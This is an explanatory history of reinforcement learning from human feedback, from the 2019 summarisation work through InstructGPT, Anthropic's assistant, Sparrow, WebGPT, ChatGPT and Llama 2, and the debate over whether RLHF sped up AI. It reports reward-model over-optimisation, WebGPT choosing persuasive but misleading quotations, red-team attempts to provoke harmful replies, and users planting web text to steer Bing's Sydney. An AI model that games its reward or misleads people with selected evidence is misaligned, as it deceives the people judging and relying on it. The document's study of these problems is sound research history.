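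Collecting comparisons throughout training made this harder to catch. Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, had to return answers quickly, and by the time it identified a careless worker, the reward model had often already learned from that person's choices. A fault in any part of the system could also stop the whole run. Fresh comparisons did improve the summaries, however. Labellers preferred summaries from the model trained this way about two times in three over those from a model whose comparisons all came from the original GPT-2. Ziegler and colleagues decided to work in batches in future, finishing each round of comparisons and training before starting the next.

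Their most striking failure came from a programming error that reversed the sign of the reward, so the model trained towards whatever the reward model scored lowest. That reversal alone would also have turned the KL penalty into a bonus for drifting from the original model, and the model would have written gibberish. But the error reversed the penalty's sign too, so it still kept the text fluent. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only after training had finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop a run, like the cord that halts Toyota's assembly lines.

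### Better judgements and larger models

Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues then returned to Reddit summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), using larger models and working much more closely with the labellers. The models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and the same design as GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. The dataset contained 123,169 posts with summaries by their authors, and the researchers collected 64,832 comparisons.

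The researchers first compared summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements, then wrote detailed instructions. New labellers went through paid training and continued only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before comparing summaries, labellers wrote down what they understood from each one without having seen the post, which exposed ambiguities that were easy to miss after reading it. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the least accurate labellers. In one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Because each choice was between two summaries, random choices would agree 50 percent of the time.

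Each RLHF model began with supervised fine-tuning on human summaries and was then trained against the reward model with a KL penalty. Labellers preferred the smaller RLHF model's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written of their own posts 61 percent of the time. A model ten times its size, trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, reached 43 percent, and the larger RLHF model reached about 70 percent.

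Some of this improvement came from the RLHF models learning to write longer summaries within the 48-token limit (a token is a word or part of one), which could cover more of the post. When the researchers adjusted for length, the larger model's figure fell to about 65 percent. They estimated that length explained about a third of its lead over supervised fine-tuning.

Another difficulty is that the supervised models imitated Reddit users, whose summaries were sometimes poor, so even a model that imitated them well would write some poor summaries. In a fair comparison, labellers would have spent the same amount of time writing excellent summaries, and a model would have been fine-tuned on those. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this but could not afford it. Their experiment shows that RLHF can far outperform imitation of existing examples, but it doesn't show how much RLHF would improve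 on imitation of excellent ones.

The models also performed well on news articles, which they had not been trained to summarise. The larger one did almost as well as a model of the same size that had been trained on news summaries. This makes it less likely that the method had only taught the models the habits of one website.

The researchers used the news articles to re-examine the puzzling preferences of 2019. Even the carefully trained labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the official summary. The researchers examined 143 of these judgements, including 20 in which the labeller strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of those 20 cases the official summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article. The official summaries were highlights from the news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline, so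 the earlier labellers had good reason to reject many of them. On Reddit, however, the new labellers rated simple copying poorly, which suggests that the earlier ones had used a poor standard there.

### How far to push a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues also measured over-optimisation directly. They trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a different β, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with the human-written ones. As the policies moved away from the starting model, people at first liked the summaries more. Beyond a certain distance they liked them less, although the reward model predicted continued improvement. For the policies furthest from the starting model, its predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

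For the main results, the researchers set β at 0.05. The larger model ended training with an average log ratio of 14, so a typical summary had become roughly a million times likelier than under the starting model. Token probabilities multiply, so a 40-token summary becomes that much likelier when each token is only about 42 percent likelier than before.

Earlier researchers had often trained summarisation models on ROUGE, an automatic score that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human one. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE instead of by the reward model, quality stopped improving sooner and peaked at a much lower level. The learned reward was the better target, though not one to maximise without limit. It also favoured longer summaries. Given a summary and an improved, shorter version, people chose the improved one 76 percent of the time, while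 the larger reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time.

In the Atari experiments, people had kept the policy from exploiting the reward model by judging new behaviour as it appeared. With language models, researchers could leave the reward model fixed during a training run, because the KL penalty kept the policy close to the text that people had already judged. This was much easier to organise. But the penalty only limits how far the policy can move from that text, and researchers still have to ask people at what point the summaries begin to get worse.

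The work had become more expensive. In 2017, the researchers had put the cost of 5,000 comparisons at $36. Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of hours of labellers' time, and training the larger model by RL took the equivalent of running one graphics processor for about 320 days. This was within an AI company's budget but beyond that of most academic groups.

Both papers on language gave safety as a reason for the work. Ziegler and colleagues described learning from human preferences as important for capabilities as well as safety, and wanted to use language in later schemes such as debate and recursive reward modelling. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that invented facts in a summary are easy to spot and do little harm, but that more powerful systems would make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. According to Christiano, the 2020 method seemed ready for use in products, and some of the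 team then applied it there, which led to InstructGPT.

### Human feedback on language outside the safety teams

Researchers in machine translation were working on similar ideas for practical reasons. Good human translations are expensive, but a user can rate a translation in seconds. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) trained a translation system entirely on ratings from a program that imitated human raters. The paper was already using the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" a month after the OpenAI and DeepMind paper appeared. Its method combined an RL algorithm from 2016 with a standard translation network, so it was not based on the work on robots and games. The method improved the usual translation scores and worked even when the simulated ratings were coarse, skewed and inconsistent.

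Real users were harder to learn from. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tried to improve a translation system using about 148,000 user ratings from an online shopping site. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) later reported that the ratings were so unreliable that the system learned nothing from them. The site's users had no training in the task, and nobody checked their answers. Stiennon and colleagues spent most of their effort on training raters and checking their answers.

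In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) therefore studied whether people give more reliable feedback when they compare two translations or when they give marks out of five. They also trained a translation system on rewards learned from human feedback. Leike and colleagues cited this work alongside the 2017 paper as an example of deep networks learning from human preferences. Ziegler and colleagues also had GPT-2, a general language model from which they could make both the policy and the reward model.

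*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* criticised OpenAI's language researchers for never evaluating how reliable comparisons were. This is too harsh, since both OpenAI papers report how often people agreed, but neither ran a controlled test of comparisons against ratings. Ziegler and colleagues had tried ratings from 1 to 10 and dropped them because good labellers used the scale differently and their ratings drifted as the model changed.

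Jaques and colleagues (2019) trained a dialogue system on people's implicit preferences, which a program infers from a conversation without asking the user for a judgement. This takes no effort from the user, but the developer must decide which signs show that someone is satisfied, a problem that Cobot's designers had met in 2000. The method extended the group's earlier work on generating melodies and molecules, which was also the source of the KL penalty.

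The closest parallel to OpenAI's work was in summarisation. Florian Böhm and colleagues (2019) learned a reward function from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used it to train a policy with RL. People preferred this policy's summaries to those of a policy trained with ROUGE as its reward. Ziegler and colleagues described the work as concurrent with their own paper and more detailed in its analysis of the news data. However, Böhm and colleagues covered only one dataset, used far fewer human judgements, and did not use a language model on the scale of GPT-2.

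By 2019, a group outside the safety teams had combined a learned reward with RL to write summaries, at about the same time as OpenAI. Others would therefore probably have applied RLHF to language without OpenAI's team. They would have been less likely to have models as large or labels as careful by 2020, because both required a company willing to spend money on this problem. The group's work came two years after the 2017 paper, so it is not evidence of what would have happened without that paper.

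### Whether RLHF was a reason to build larger models

OpenAI's safety researchers fine-tuned language models and also helped build them. Dario Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he has connected that work with human feedback. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao, who quotes him in her book *Empire of AI*, that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". According to Hao, the original GPT was too limited for this, so Amodei worked with Radford to build a larger one.

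*Building Anthropic* is a recorded conversation among the founders of Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei and other former OpenAI staff set up in 2021. One of them, apparently Amodei, calls RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the earlier models were not smart enough for it. Irving gives a similar account in a passage from Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, which Richard Ngo quotes in *What just happened?*. He recalls that the team struggled for a while to get language models to follow instructions, and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

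The experiments partly support these recollections. Christiano's prototype failed with weaker language models in 2017, but the same approach worked on GPT-2 two years later. RLHF needs a policy that sometimes writes something good for people to prefer, and a reward model that can tell good text from bad. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the reward model's size improved its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points from doubling the number of comparisons. Researchers who wanted better RLHF therefore had a technical reason to want larger models.

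But "the whole reason" is too strong, even by the founders' own account. In the same recording, they say they hoped language models would give AI systems an implicit understanding of human values. They also say the safety team studied scaling to forecast progress, so that other people would take the risks seriously. The original GPT was mainly Radford and Sutskever's project and did not begin as a test bed for human feedback.

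OpenAI had many other motives for building GPT-3. Hao reports that, after GPT-2, Amodei began to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest path to artificial general intelligence. He argued that OpenAI should build them as quickly as possible but delay releasing them, to lengthen its lead over competitors. Sutskever wanted to test his belief that transformers would keep improving with size. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI leader, wanted to raise the company's profile, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to take the biggest risk he could. OpenAI also needed money. In April 2019 its researchers showed an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates, who had doubts about Microsoft's planned investment and wanted an AI that could answer questions about books. Ngo adds that, as he understands it, Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

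The sizes of the models also suggest that RLHF was not the only reason for building GPT-3. Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter model, about half the size of the largest GPT-2. The largest model that Stiennon and colleagues trained with RLHF had 6.7 billion parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 26 times as many. A much smaller model than GPT-3 would have been enough for these experiments. Amodei may have expected to need a model of that size for RLHF later, but his desire for a lead explains the hurry better. RLHF was probably a major reason for building GPT-2 and one of several for building GPT-3.

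The safety researchers also seem to have disagreed about scaling up language models. Ngo's understanding is that, within OpenAI, Christiano opposed the strategy and Irving supported it. Ngo joined the company in 2021, the year Christiano left, so he was probably repeating what colleagues had told him. Christiano doesn't mention any objection in his own account, and he lists early language model training among his work at OpenAI. If Ngo is right, the person most closely associated with RLHF did not think RLHF required OpenAI to build larger models so quickly.

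## From InstructGPT to an industry standard, 2021 to 2023

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, but it was a base model, so customers had to give it a few worked examples to continue. OpenAI's alignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe, applied the method that had worked on Reddit summaries to the whole range of customer requests. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

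Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first had to pass a test of how well they recognised sensitive text and how often they ranked answers as the researchers did. At first the contractors also made up the prompts, because GPT-3's customers rarely typed plain instructions. OpenAI then put an early version, trained only on demonstrations, on its website and collected what customers typed into it. Nearly half of these prompts asked for free writing, such as a story. The training had four steps:

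1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts, most of them written by contractors.
2. **Rankings.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst.
3. **Reward model.** The researchers trained a network with 6 billion parameters to predict the rankings. They used it for policies of every size, because a reward model with 175 billion parameters was unstable in training.
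4. **Reinforcement learning.** The supervised model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, and training raised the reward model's score for its answers. This step needed no further human work.

Rankings are an efficient way to collect comparisons. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. But each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model trained on the same answers repeatedly and overfitted to them. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt at once.

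With these steps alone, the model got worse at several standard tests of reading and translation. The researchers therefore mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the last step, which then maximised the average of:

r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + γ ln π(z)

The first two terms are the reward model's score and the KL penalty, as in the work on summaries, with the supervised model as the starting point ρ. In the new term, *z* is a passage of the original training text, and ln π(z) is higher when the model assigns that passage a higher probability. The policy was therefore trained to keep predicting ordinary text while it learned to write answers the contractors would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues set β at 0.02 and γ at 27.8, and used eight passages of ordinary text for every answer the model wrote.

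All this took little computing compared with training GPT-3, which used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the output of a machine that does a million billion calculations a second for one day. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model used 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning run used 60, together less than 2 percent of GPT-3's total.

### What the small model beat

In the best-known result, contractors preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without supervised fine-tuning. They also preferred the small model when the researchers put worked examples before GPT-3's prompt. Ouyang and colleagues did not report that the small model beat the supervised version of GPT-3.

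This is easy to get wrong because the main chart in the InstructGPT paper scores every model by how often people preferred its answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model. The researchers chose that model as the baseline because its quality was near the middle of the range. *What just happened?* quotes the result but adds, citing the chart, that the losing GPT-3 had received supervised fine-tuning. The InstructGPT paper's abstract and the chart's caption both identify the losing model as GPT-3 itself.

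The small InstructGPT had learned from both human demonstrations and rankings, while GPT-3 had learned from neither. The result shows that the two kinds of data together helped more than a hundredfold increase in size did, but not how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Comparisons between models of the same size are more informative. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85 percent of the time over plain GPT-3, 71 percent over GPT-3 with worked examples, and 73 percent over the supervised model. So RLHF added a good deal to the supervised fine-tuning that OpenAI had done. But the comparison with the supervised model was uneven, as it had been with the Reddit summaries. The test used customer prompts, and the supervised model had learned from only about 1,400 such prompts, while the reward model had learned from rankings on almost 27,000.

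The kind of example mattered too. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time. A program can grade most academic tasks, such as classification, whereas customers mostly wanted help with writing and ideas.

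Two checks made it less likely that InstructGPT had merely learned its trainers' tastes. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred its outputs about as often as those who had, and the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Still, the contractors were a narrow group, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of these contractors and the researchers who instructed them, not to human values in general.

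### Truthfulness, toxicity and lost skills

On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave true and informative answers about twice as often. Automatic scoring showed a larger improvement, from 25 to 69 percent for the largest model, but the researchers acknowledged that it exaggerated the gains. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size.

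When instructed to use respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two models were about equally toxic. When instructed to use offensive language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of social stereotypes.

The table shows how the largest models did on four standard tests when the prompt included a few examples. Higher scores are better.

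| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF without original text | RLHF with original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in the original training text recovered most of the loss here, but not on every benchmark. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and the final InstructGPT scored 15.2. The researchers also tried making the KL penalty 100 times larger on the smallest model, but this did not restore the lost scores.

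Ouyang and colleagues called such losses an "alignment tax". They wanted to keep it low because, as Leike had argued in 2018, developers might otherwise choose unaligned systems. They also wanted to test alignment methods on real customers, where failures would show up. They pointed out that several plans for supervising superhuman AI include RLHF, but accepted that work on current models did not address the problems that only superhuman systems would raise.

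Some of the remaining faults came from the contractors' instructions. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, its answer was that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, followed by a list of possibilities. The researchers had told contractors to reward answers that expressed uncertainty, and suspected that this had taught the reward model to favour hedging.

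### Teaching a model when not to help

According to Ouyang and colleagues, perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. They had told contractors to put helpfulness first when ranking answers for training, and left refusals for later work.

Anthropic took up the problem a few weeks later. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons, mostly with models of 52 billion parameters. In one, workers asked for ordinary help and chose the better of two replies at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into doing harm, for example by helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the worse reply. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

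The two aims conflict. A detailed plan for the robbery is both the more helpful reply and the more harmful one. A reward model trained mainly on one set of comparisons therefore did much worse than chance at predicting the other. A model trained by RLHF for helpfulness alone was far easier to provoke into harmful replies. Training on both sets produced an assistant that helped with most requests and politely refused some. Larger reward models handled both sets better.

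Choosing the worse reply took each conversation further into bad behaviour. This was useful for finding out what a model might do, but it gave the model few examples of handling a dangerous request well. Bai and colleagues warned others about this problem. Later that year, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness.

Anthropic also updated its models about once a week. Workers talked to the latest version, and the researchers used the new comparisons to train the next reward model and policy. This was a slower form of the continuous feedback that had kept the 2017 policies from exploiting their reward models. Workers judged the assistant to be considerably better as a result.

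To test how far they could optimize a policy against a reward model, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first model and scored it with both. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's score stayed higher than the second's. For much of training, the gain in reward was also roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence.

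Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic found no alignment tax on its larger models. RLHF made small models worse at standard tests, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better with it when the prompt contained no examples, and just as well when it contained some. Training for helpfulness and harmlessness also improved models that wrote computer code. Bai and colleagues considered this good for safety because it left developers little reason to release a model without such training. It also gave companies with no interest in safety a reason to use RLHF.

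To deal with harmful requests, DeepMind trained an assistant called Sparrow to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to have feelings (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). A rater saw one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then reported whether Sparrow had broken it. The researchers trained one reward model on these reports and another on ordinary preferences, and added their scores together.

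Raters agreed more when asked about a specific rule than when asked whether a conversation was harmful. Their agreement was 0.53 for specific rules and 0.37 for the general question, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When people tried to make the finished Sparrow break a rule, it did so in 8 percent of conversations. Training on preferences alone had made rule-breaking more common, as in Anthropic's experiments.

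The rules worked badly for insults, stereotypes, and medical and legal advice, probably in part because the researchers had protected the raters by collecting less data on sensitive rules. Rules about single replies also don't address patterns that show only across many replies. On questions about people where the right answer was "I don't know", reinforcement learning roughly doubled the model's average bias towards stereotypes, from 0.05 to 0.10 on a scale that runs to 1.

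### Helping people check the answers

A contractor comparing two answers often cannot tell which is true. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried to make this easier by having GPT-3 look things up. The model wrote simple commands to search the web, follow links and save quotations. It then wrote an answer based on the quotations, and contractors judged whether the quotations supported it. Christiano and his colleague Beth Barnes had suggested the project.

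The model first imitated about 6,000 recordings of people using the same browser to answer questions, most of which came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The researchers then trained a reward model on about 21,500 comparisons between answers. People preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answer 69 percent of the time.

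That version wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest, without using reinforcement learning. People preferred these answers to the imitation model's 68 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for answers from reinforcement learning alone. Combining the two methods helped little more than choosing among answers alone. Nakano and colleagues also found that carefully tuning the imitation model closed much of its initial gap with reinforcement learning. WebGPT is therefore good evidence for learned reward models but only weak evidence for RLHF in the narrow sense.

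References also gave the model a new way to mislead. Contractors judged whether the quotations supported the answer, so training rewarded the model for picking quotations they found convincing, even if better evidence pointed the other way. When asked whether a wish will come true, WebGPT cited a source to say that the power of thought could make it so. The researchers suggested using debate, in which models are trained to find evidence on both sides. They also worried that citations would make users trust wrong answers more.

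Sparrow similarly showed raters evidence from Google, and they judged 78 percent of its answers with evidence to be both plausible and supported. Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind chose conversation as the task partly to gain experience for a time when AI systems would discuss difficult judgements with the people supervising them. As an example, they described how several of them had argued in their office over whether one of Sparrow's replies assumed a user's gender. One person made a mistake, and a second corrected it but missed a better reply that Sparrow could have given. The researchers thought people would need this kind of discussion to judge subtle cases, and that capable AI systems could take part in it.

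### How ChatGPT came about

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and reinforcement learning specialist who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, led the creation of ChatGPT. He told Manke, in an interview for the University of California, Berkeley, that the first work resembling ChatGPT's training was the 2017 paper on human preferences, which he credited to OpenAI's safety team. He decided to "jump on the bandwagon" after that team's work on summaries, around the time GPT-3 finished training.

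He began with WebGPT. According to *What just happened?*, he presented it as an alignment project, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, he told Patel that people who ask a question usually want to ask another, so his team decided that the next version should hold a conversation. They built it on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022. The new model already knew so much that browsing added little, he said, and the team worked on browsing less and less. A former member of the team described ChatGPT to Richard Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

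InstructGPT was a separate project inside OpenAI, and a more important one because its models were on sale. When the company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, it applied the InstructGPT methods to the model, and the results were impressive enough that people forgot about chat for a while. Schulman's team kept working on chat and eventually combined the InstructGPT data with their own conversations. ChatGPT took its question-and-answer format and much of its code from WebGPT, and some of its data and techniques from InstructGPT.

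Schulman found that conversation made the contractors' work easier. "Complete this text in a helpful way" is a vague instruction, but most people have an idea of how a helpful robot should talk. Early versions of the model would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi. About 30 examples of the model explaining that it could not do such things were enough to correct this, and the correction extended to abilities that the examples did not mention.

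Few people at OpenAI expected much from the release. Schulman told Manke that 30 or 40 friends and relatives had tried the chatbot and liked it, but none raved about it, and that his colleagues were more interested in GPT-4. Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that some testers did not know what to talk to it about. OpenAI tried building chatbots for particular professions instead but lacked the data, so it released the general one almost as a last resort. Greg Brockman, the company's president, admitted he had doubted that it would work.

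ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people used it within five days. Sam Altman said he would have expected about a tenth of the excitement. Schulman thought it caught on because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality and made things up slightly less, and because it spread as people showed one another what to do with it. People dispute whether it needed RLHF to catch on.

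### The spread to other developers

The reception changed what other companies thought was worth building. Kahn reports that Google declared an internal emergency, and that Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more in OpenAI, whose expected revenue for 2022 was under $30 million. *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024) describes a race between laboratories, which led several to release models anyone could download and modify.

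Meta's Llama models became some of the most popular of these. The first Llama was not trained with RLHF, and its licence ruled out commercial use. In July 2023, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) presented its successor, with versions of up to 70 billion parameters and a set of chat models. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) identifies RLHF as one of the notable changes from the first Llama, along with data chosen for safety and a licence that allowed commercial use. Companies that had never trained a reward model could now build products on a model trained with RLHF.

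The author lists of these papers show how far the method had spread beyond the people who developed it. For each paper, the table names the authors who had also co-written the OpenAI and DeepMind papers on human feedback between 2017 and 2020.

| System | Developer | Authors from the earlier papers |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (2021) | OpenAI | Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang |
| InstructGPT (2022) | OpenAI | Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang, Ryan Lowe |
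| Helpful and harmless assistant (2022) | Anthropic | Dario Amodei, Tom Brown |
| Sparrow (2022) | DeepMind | Geoffrey Irving |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Meta | None |

Before ChatGPT, a small group of people had carried the method between three companies. Other companies were also training chatbots on human judgements, but in different ways. Google used people's ratings to train LaMDA through supervised fine-tuning and by having it rank its own candidate replies. For BlenderBot 3, released in 2022, Meta collected ratings of single replies instead of comparisons. Glaese and colleagues noted that neither chatbot used reinforcement learning.

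Meta therefore went from a chatbot without reinforcement learning to one trained with RLHF in about a year, and did so without any of the earlier authors. Its engineers could follow OpenAI's and Anthropic's published methods, and ChatGPT's success gave them a reason to. Llama 2 is strong evidence that a well-funded company could copy RLHF quickly, but much weaker evidence that Meta or Google would have settled on the method by 2023 if nobody had shown them that it worked.

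## The argument over whether RLHF sped up AI, 2022 to 2026

In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's launch, Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defending his decision to work on the method. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that RLHF had helped start an arms race between Google and Microsoft.

Christiano argued that safety researchers are a small share of the people working on AI and are not trying to speed it up, so any progress they cause by accident should be a small share of the total. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones.

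Habryka thought RLHF was an exception because it removed an obstacle to selling language models. He said he had been arguing this for two years. He recalled Christiano replying that if RLHF mattered so much commercially, more people focused on capabilities would already be working on it, though Habryka said he might be misremembering the details.

RLHF can have cost the world much time only if all four claims in this table are true.

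| Claim | Habryka's view | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT needed RLHF | RLHF accounts for at least half of ChatGPT's impact | Supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect |
| ChatGPT raised investment in AI | By about $10 billion | Plausible, if this means 2 to 5 percent of all AI investment |
| The release brought powerful AI closer | By 8 to 16 weeks | By 1 to 4 weeks |
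| Nobody else would soon have done the same | No independent company had a working system | Someone would have done it once it mattered commercially |

### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

Habryka began by saying RLHF was more or less the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a considerably stronger model than GPT-3. Christiano thought ChatGPT took off because it talked directly to users, was easy to try, and reached a public that had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected people to find out sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out.

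Habryka replied that good example conversations would have been much harder to produce, and that supervised fine-tuning would have given OpenAI less control over what the chatbot said. He considered controversial remarks the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought those chatbots had failed mainly because the models behind them were far weaker.

Two models that OpenAI sold to developers in 2022 offer some evidence. The company fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest advantage for text-davinci-003. One commenter, whose small Turing tests of text-davinci-002 had gone poorly, found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003,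 but more annoying.

This comparison can show roughly what reinforcement learning added to a model that had already learned from human ratings, but not how much human feedback contributed overall, because both models were trained with it. OpenAI also warned that its models might differ in their training data, which may explain some of the improvement. A commenter pointed out that scores on ordinary tasks reveal little about what happens when thousands of people try to make a chatbot misbehave, which is what a large company worries about before a launch.

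Microsoft had that experience in February 2023, when it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, threatened and insulted some users. Habryka thought Microsoft had trained it with the best available alternative to RLHF and that the result was not a viable product. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

Habryka was relying on guesses by the independent writer Gwern Branwen about how Sydney was trained. Sydney could also read web pages, and users planted text online to steer it, so it faced a kind of attack that ChatGPT did not. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the fine-tuning badly. Sydney often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though their developers had not used RLHF either. Sydney therefore shows that a company could embarrass itself by using an alternative to RLHF carelessly,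 but it does not show that a careful alternative would have had the same result.

LIMA, a model that Meta and several universities presented in May 2023, is better evidence of what careful supervised fine-tuning can do. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 well-chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. Human judges rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than text-davinci-003's 65 percent of the time. This supports Christiano's view that people would have enjoyed talking to a model without RLHF. But the two had different base models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. LIMA's developers also said it was less robust than commercial products, and it answered safely on only 80 percent of a small set of sensitive prompts.

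AlpacaFarm, a Stanford project from the same year, did start from one base model. Human judges preferred that model to text-davinci-003 about 44 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning, and about 55 percent after reinforcement learning against a reward model. Robert Kirk and colleagues later found that models trained with RLHF handled inputs unlike the training data better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, but gave less varied answers. These experiments used much smaller models than ChatGPT, and a bigger budget could have bought better supervised examples.

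Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, gave RLHF more credit. Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and then on governance at OpenAI, quotes him in *What just happened?* as saying of DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." But Hassabis was comparing Sparrow with raw networks, which almost everyone agrees made poor chatbots. The dispute is about how much RLHF adds to good supervised fine-tuning.

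One commenter on Christiano's post guessed that the two methods differ modestly in how often they produce good answers and more in how well they avoid bad ones. Most of this evidence fits that guess. OpenAI could probably have launched a popular chatbot in 2022 without RLHF, but the chatbot would have been somewhat worse and more likely to cause a scandal. Habryka's estimate that RLHF accounts for at least half of ChatGPT's impact is therefore hard to support, unless the risk of scandal would have stopped the launch.

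### Whether ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion

Christiano at first thought $10 billion was far too high, partly because he took it to refer mainly to OpenAI. Habryka meant the whole industry. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, including what companies such as Google and Microsoft spent internally. He then reasoned as follows:

1. Investment varies by about 50 percent from year to year, which is $100 billion to $250 billion.
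2. About half of that variation depends on which products succeed, or $50 billion to $125 billion.
3. ChatGPT would therefore have to explain between 8 and 20 percent of the part that depends on products to account for $10 billion.

Habryka thought this was reasonable because ChatGPT was by far the biggest AI product in years. He raised his figure for its impact by half after it was estimated to have reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

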